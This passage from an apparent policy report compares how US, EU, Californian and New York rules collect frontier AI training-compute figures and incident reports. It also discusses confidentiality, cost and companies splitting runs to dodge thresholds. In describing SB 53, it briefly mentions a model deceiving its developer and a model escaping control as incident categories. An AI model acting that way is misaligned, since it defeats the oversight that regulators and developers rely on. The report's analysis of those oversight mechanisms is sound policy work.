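Several bills in Congress could help. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers would have to hand over code, data and technical details on request. Another proposal, which is not about catastrophic risk, would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The agency would publish most of each report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves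 AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If the reports included electricity use, outsiders could estimate compute much more accurately.

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above this threshold but below the American one. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it.

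Suppose a company plans a 90-day run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At a steady speed the run would pass the threshold on day 18, but the company knows this from its plan, so the two-week notification period would normally begin before training does. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the total from either the hardware or the model's design, as long as they believe the estimate is within 30 per cent of the true figure.

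The developer's notice must include the information showing that the model meets the test. The developer must also keep technical documents that include the training compute, and give them to the AI Office on request. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk but protects confidential details. The AI Office may therefore know the training compute of leading American models even though the US Secretary of Homeland Security has no right to ask for it.

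A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period, normally three months. It is supposed to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. This procedure is easier than the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would require Congress to approve any new definition. A quick procedure is useful because training compute grows fivefold a year. But the number of reported models could fall merely because the Commission had raised the threshold,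 so a risk office would need the compute figures as well as the count.

### California's emergency-services office

California is unusual in having AI developers report to emergency managers. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires.

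Every three months, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. This requirement directly addresses the problem of companies using powerful models privately for months. However, a developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, and it only has to send a summary if it has made an assessment.

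Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the law's incident categories require that someone has been hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might count only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a clear increase in catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents, which could have helped in that case because Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack.

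From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to cover the quarterly summaries, so the warnings in them, which come earlier than the incidents and are more useful, may stay inside the office.

SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk than federal law does. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, an attack or crime that an AI carries out largely unsupervised, or a model escaping control. An assessor who counted the Californian reports as threats to civilization would greatly exaggerate the danger.

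Developers also do not have to tell the office how much compute they used. The law uses compute only to determine which developers it covers, so the office can infer that a covered company has passed 10^26 operations, but not by how much. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### New York, Illinois and the missing link

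New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law and uses the same compute threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The department has long experience examining companies but much less experience planning for mass casualties. Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315.

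Federal rules may override all three. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require developers of the most capable systems to report incidents and submit to independent review. The original version would have overridden the state laws, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lau and colleagues report that one sponsor is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to make companies disclose work on recursive self-improvement.

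| | Proposed US rule | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute that triggers duties | 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What developers report | Current and planned runs and clusters | Models above the threshold | Internal-use risk summaries and incidents | Incidents |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
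| Timing | Every quarter | Within two weeks | Usually every three months; 15 days for incidents | 72 hours for incidents |
| Compute totals | For clusters; possible for models | Yes | No | None known |
| Status in December 2026 | Abandoned | In force | In force | Begins in January 2027 |

None of the laws in the table appears to require anyone to send compute totals to the body that assesses national catastrophic risk. California's law comes closest in one respect, because the state's emergency office already studies the state's other hazards, and the law allows that office or the Attorney General to pass reports to the federal government. Neither has to do so, and the reports don't include compute totals.

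The European Commission holds the compute figures and also compiles an overview of disaster risks facing the EU. It could combine the two without a new power, but the AI Act does not require it to. In the United States, the 2022 Act includes someone from the Commerce Department in the risk assessment, but that person has no regular compute reports to contribute. Britain has no compute threshold, and AISI has no power to demand the figures.

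Any law that collected totals would need a short clause to send them to the officials who assess national risks. For example, Congress could require the Department of Commerce to send the Department of Homeland Security three figures every six months: the size of the largest training run, the number of runs above 10^26 operations and the total capacity of reported clusters. In Britain, the clause would send the figures to the officials who maintain the National Security Risk Assessment. They would not need the names of the companies.

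### Secrecy, cost and stolen data

Developers can reasonably claim that their training compute is a trade secret, because a rival could use it to judge how a model was made and what the next one might cost. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to disclose such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. California exempts its reports from public-records requests.

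Publishing only totals is a poor compromise between transparency and confidentiality when few companies report. If two developers disclosed runs and the government published the sum, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With three, each would learn the sum of its rivals' figures. Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to meet its thresholds, so this problem could arise in practice. A government could publish a rounded figure some months late and give the risk office the exact one immediately.

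Cost is a weaker objection. Commerce estimated that complying with its rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or a sixth of one full-time job. Even if the estimate were several times too low, the work would cost little compared with a $100 million training run. Small companies would mostly be exempt, because they can't afford enough compute to reach the threshold.

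Theft is a more serious danger. The Congressional Research Service warns that putting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. The simplest protection is to collect less. Stolen safety-test results might show a thief how to misuse a model, while a stolen list of compute totals would reveal something about each company's progress. A risk office needs only the totals, so it should keep them apart from test results and never hold a model's parameters. Commerce was sensible to ask for advice on storing the data, since its proposal had companies sending their notifications by email.

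### Runs that developers split or move abroad

A company could try to stay below a threshold by counting the stages of a model's training separately. If it used 7 × 10^25 operations in the main training and another 7 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total of 1.4 × 10^26 would exceed the American threshold, but neither stage would exceed it alone. Commerce's proposal counted both as training but didn't clearly state that companies had to add them together. California's law requires companies to do so, and the EU also counts the cumulative total.

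Splitting the work among cloud companies is harder to detect. The November export rule deals with it by adding up capacity across linked data centres and covering access through intermediaries. A domestic reporting law could do the same by requiring each operator to report large customers to one office, which would match the names.

Moving a training run abroad would avoid some rules but not others. The Commerce Department's proposal covered American companies and their foreign branches, but probably not a subsidiary incorporated in another country. European law applies wherever a model was trained, as long as the developer offers it in the EU, so it does not cover models kept for private use. Export controls apply to the chips rather than the company or the model, so they can cover data centres in countries with no AI law.

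Some governments and companies are starting to track AI chips. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify where its chips are.

*Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposes a registry of large collections of chips. If a developer moved a run to a subsidiary's data centre, the chips there would still be on the list. The registry would miss smuggled chips, and it would not show how the listed chips were used. Chaudhry also proposes a confidential channel for employees, who are probably the most likely to know about a run that their company has hidden.
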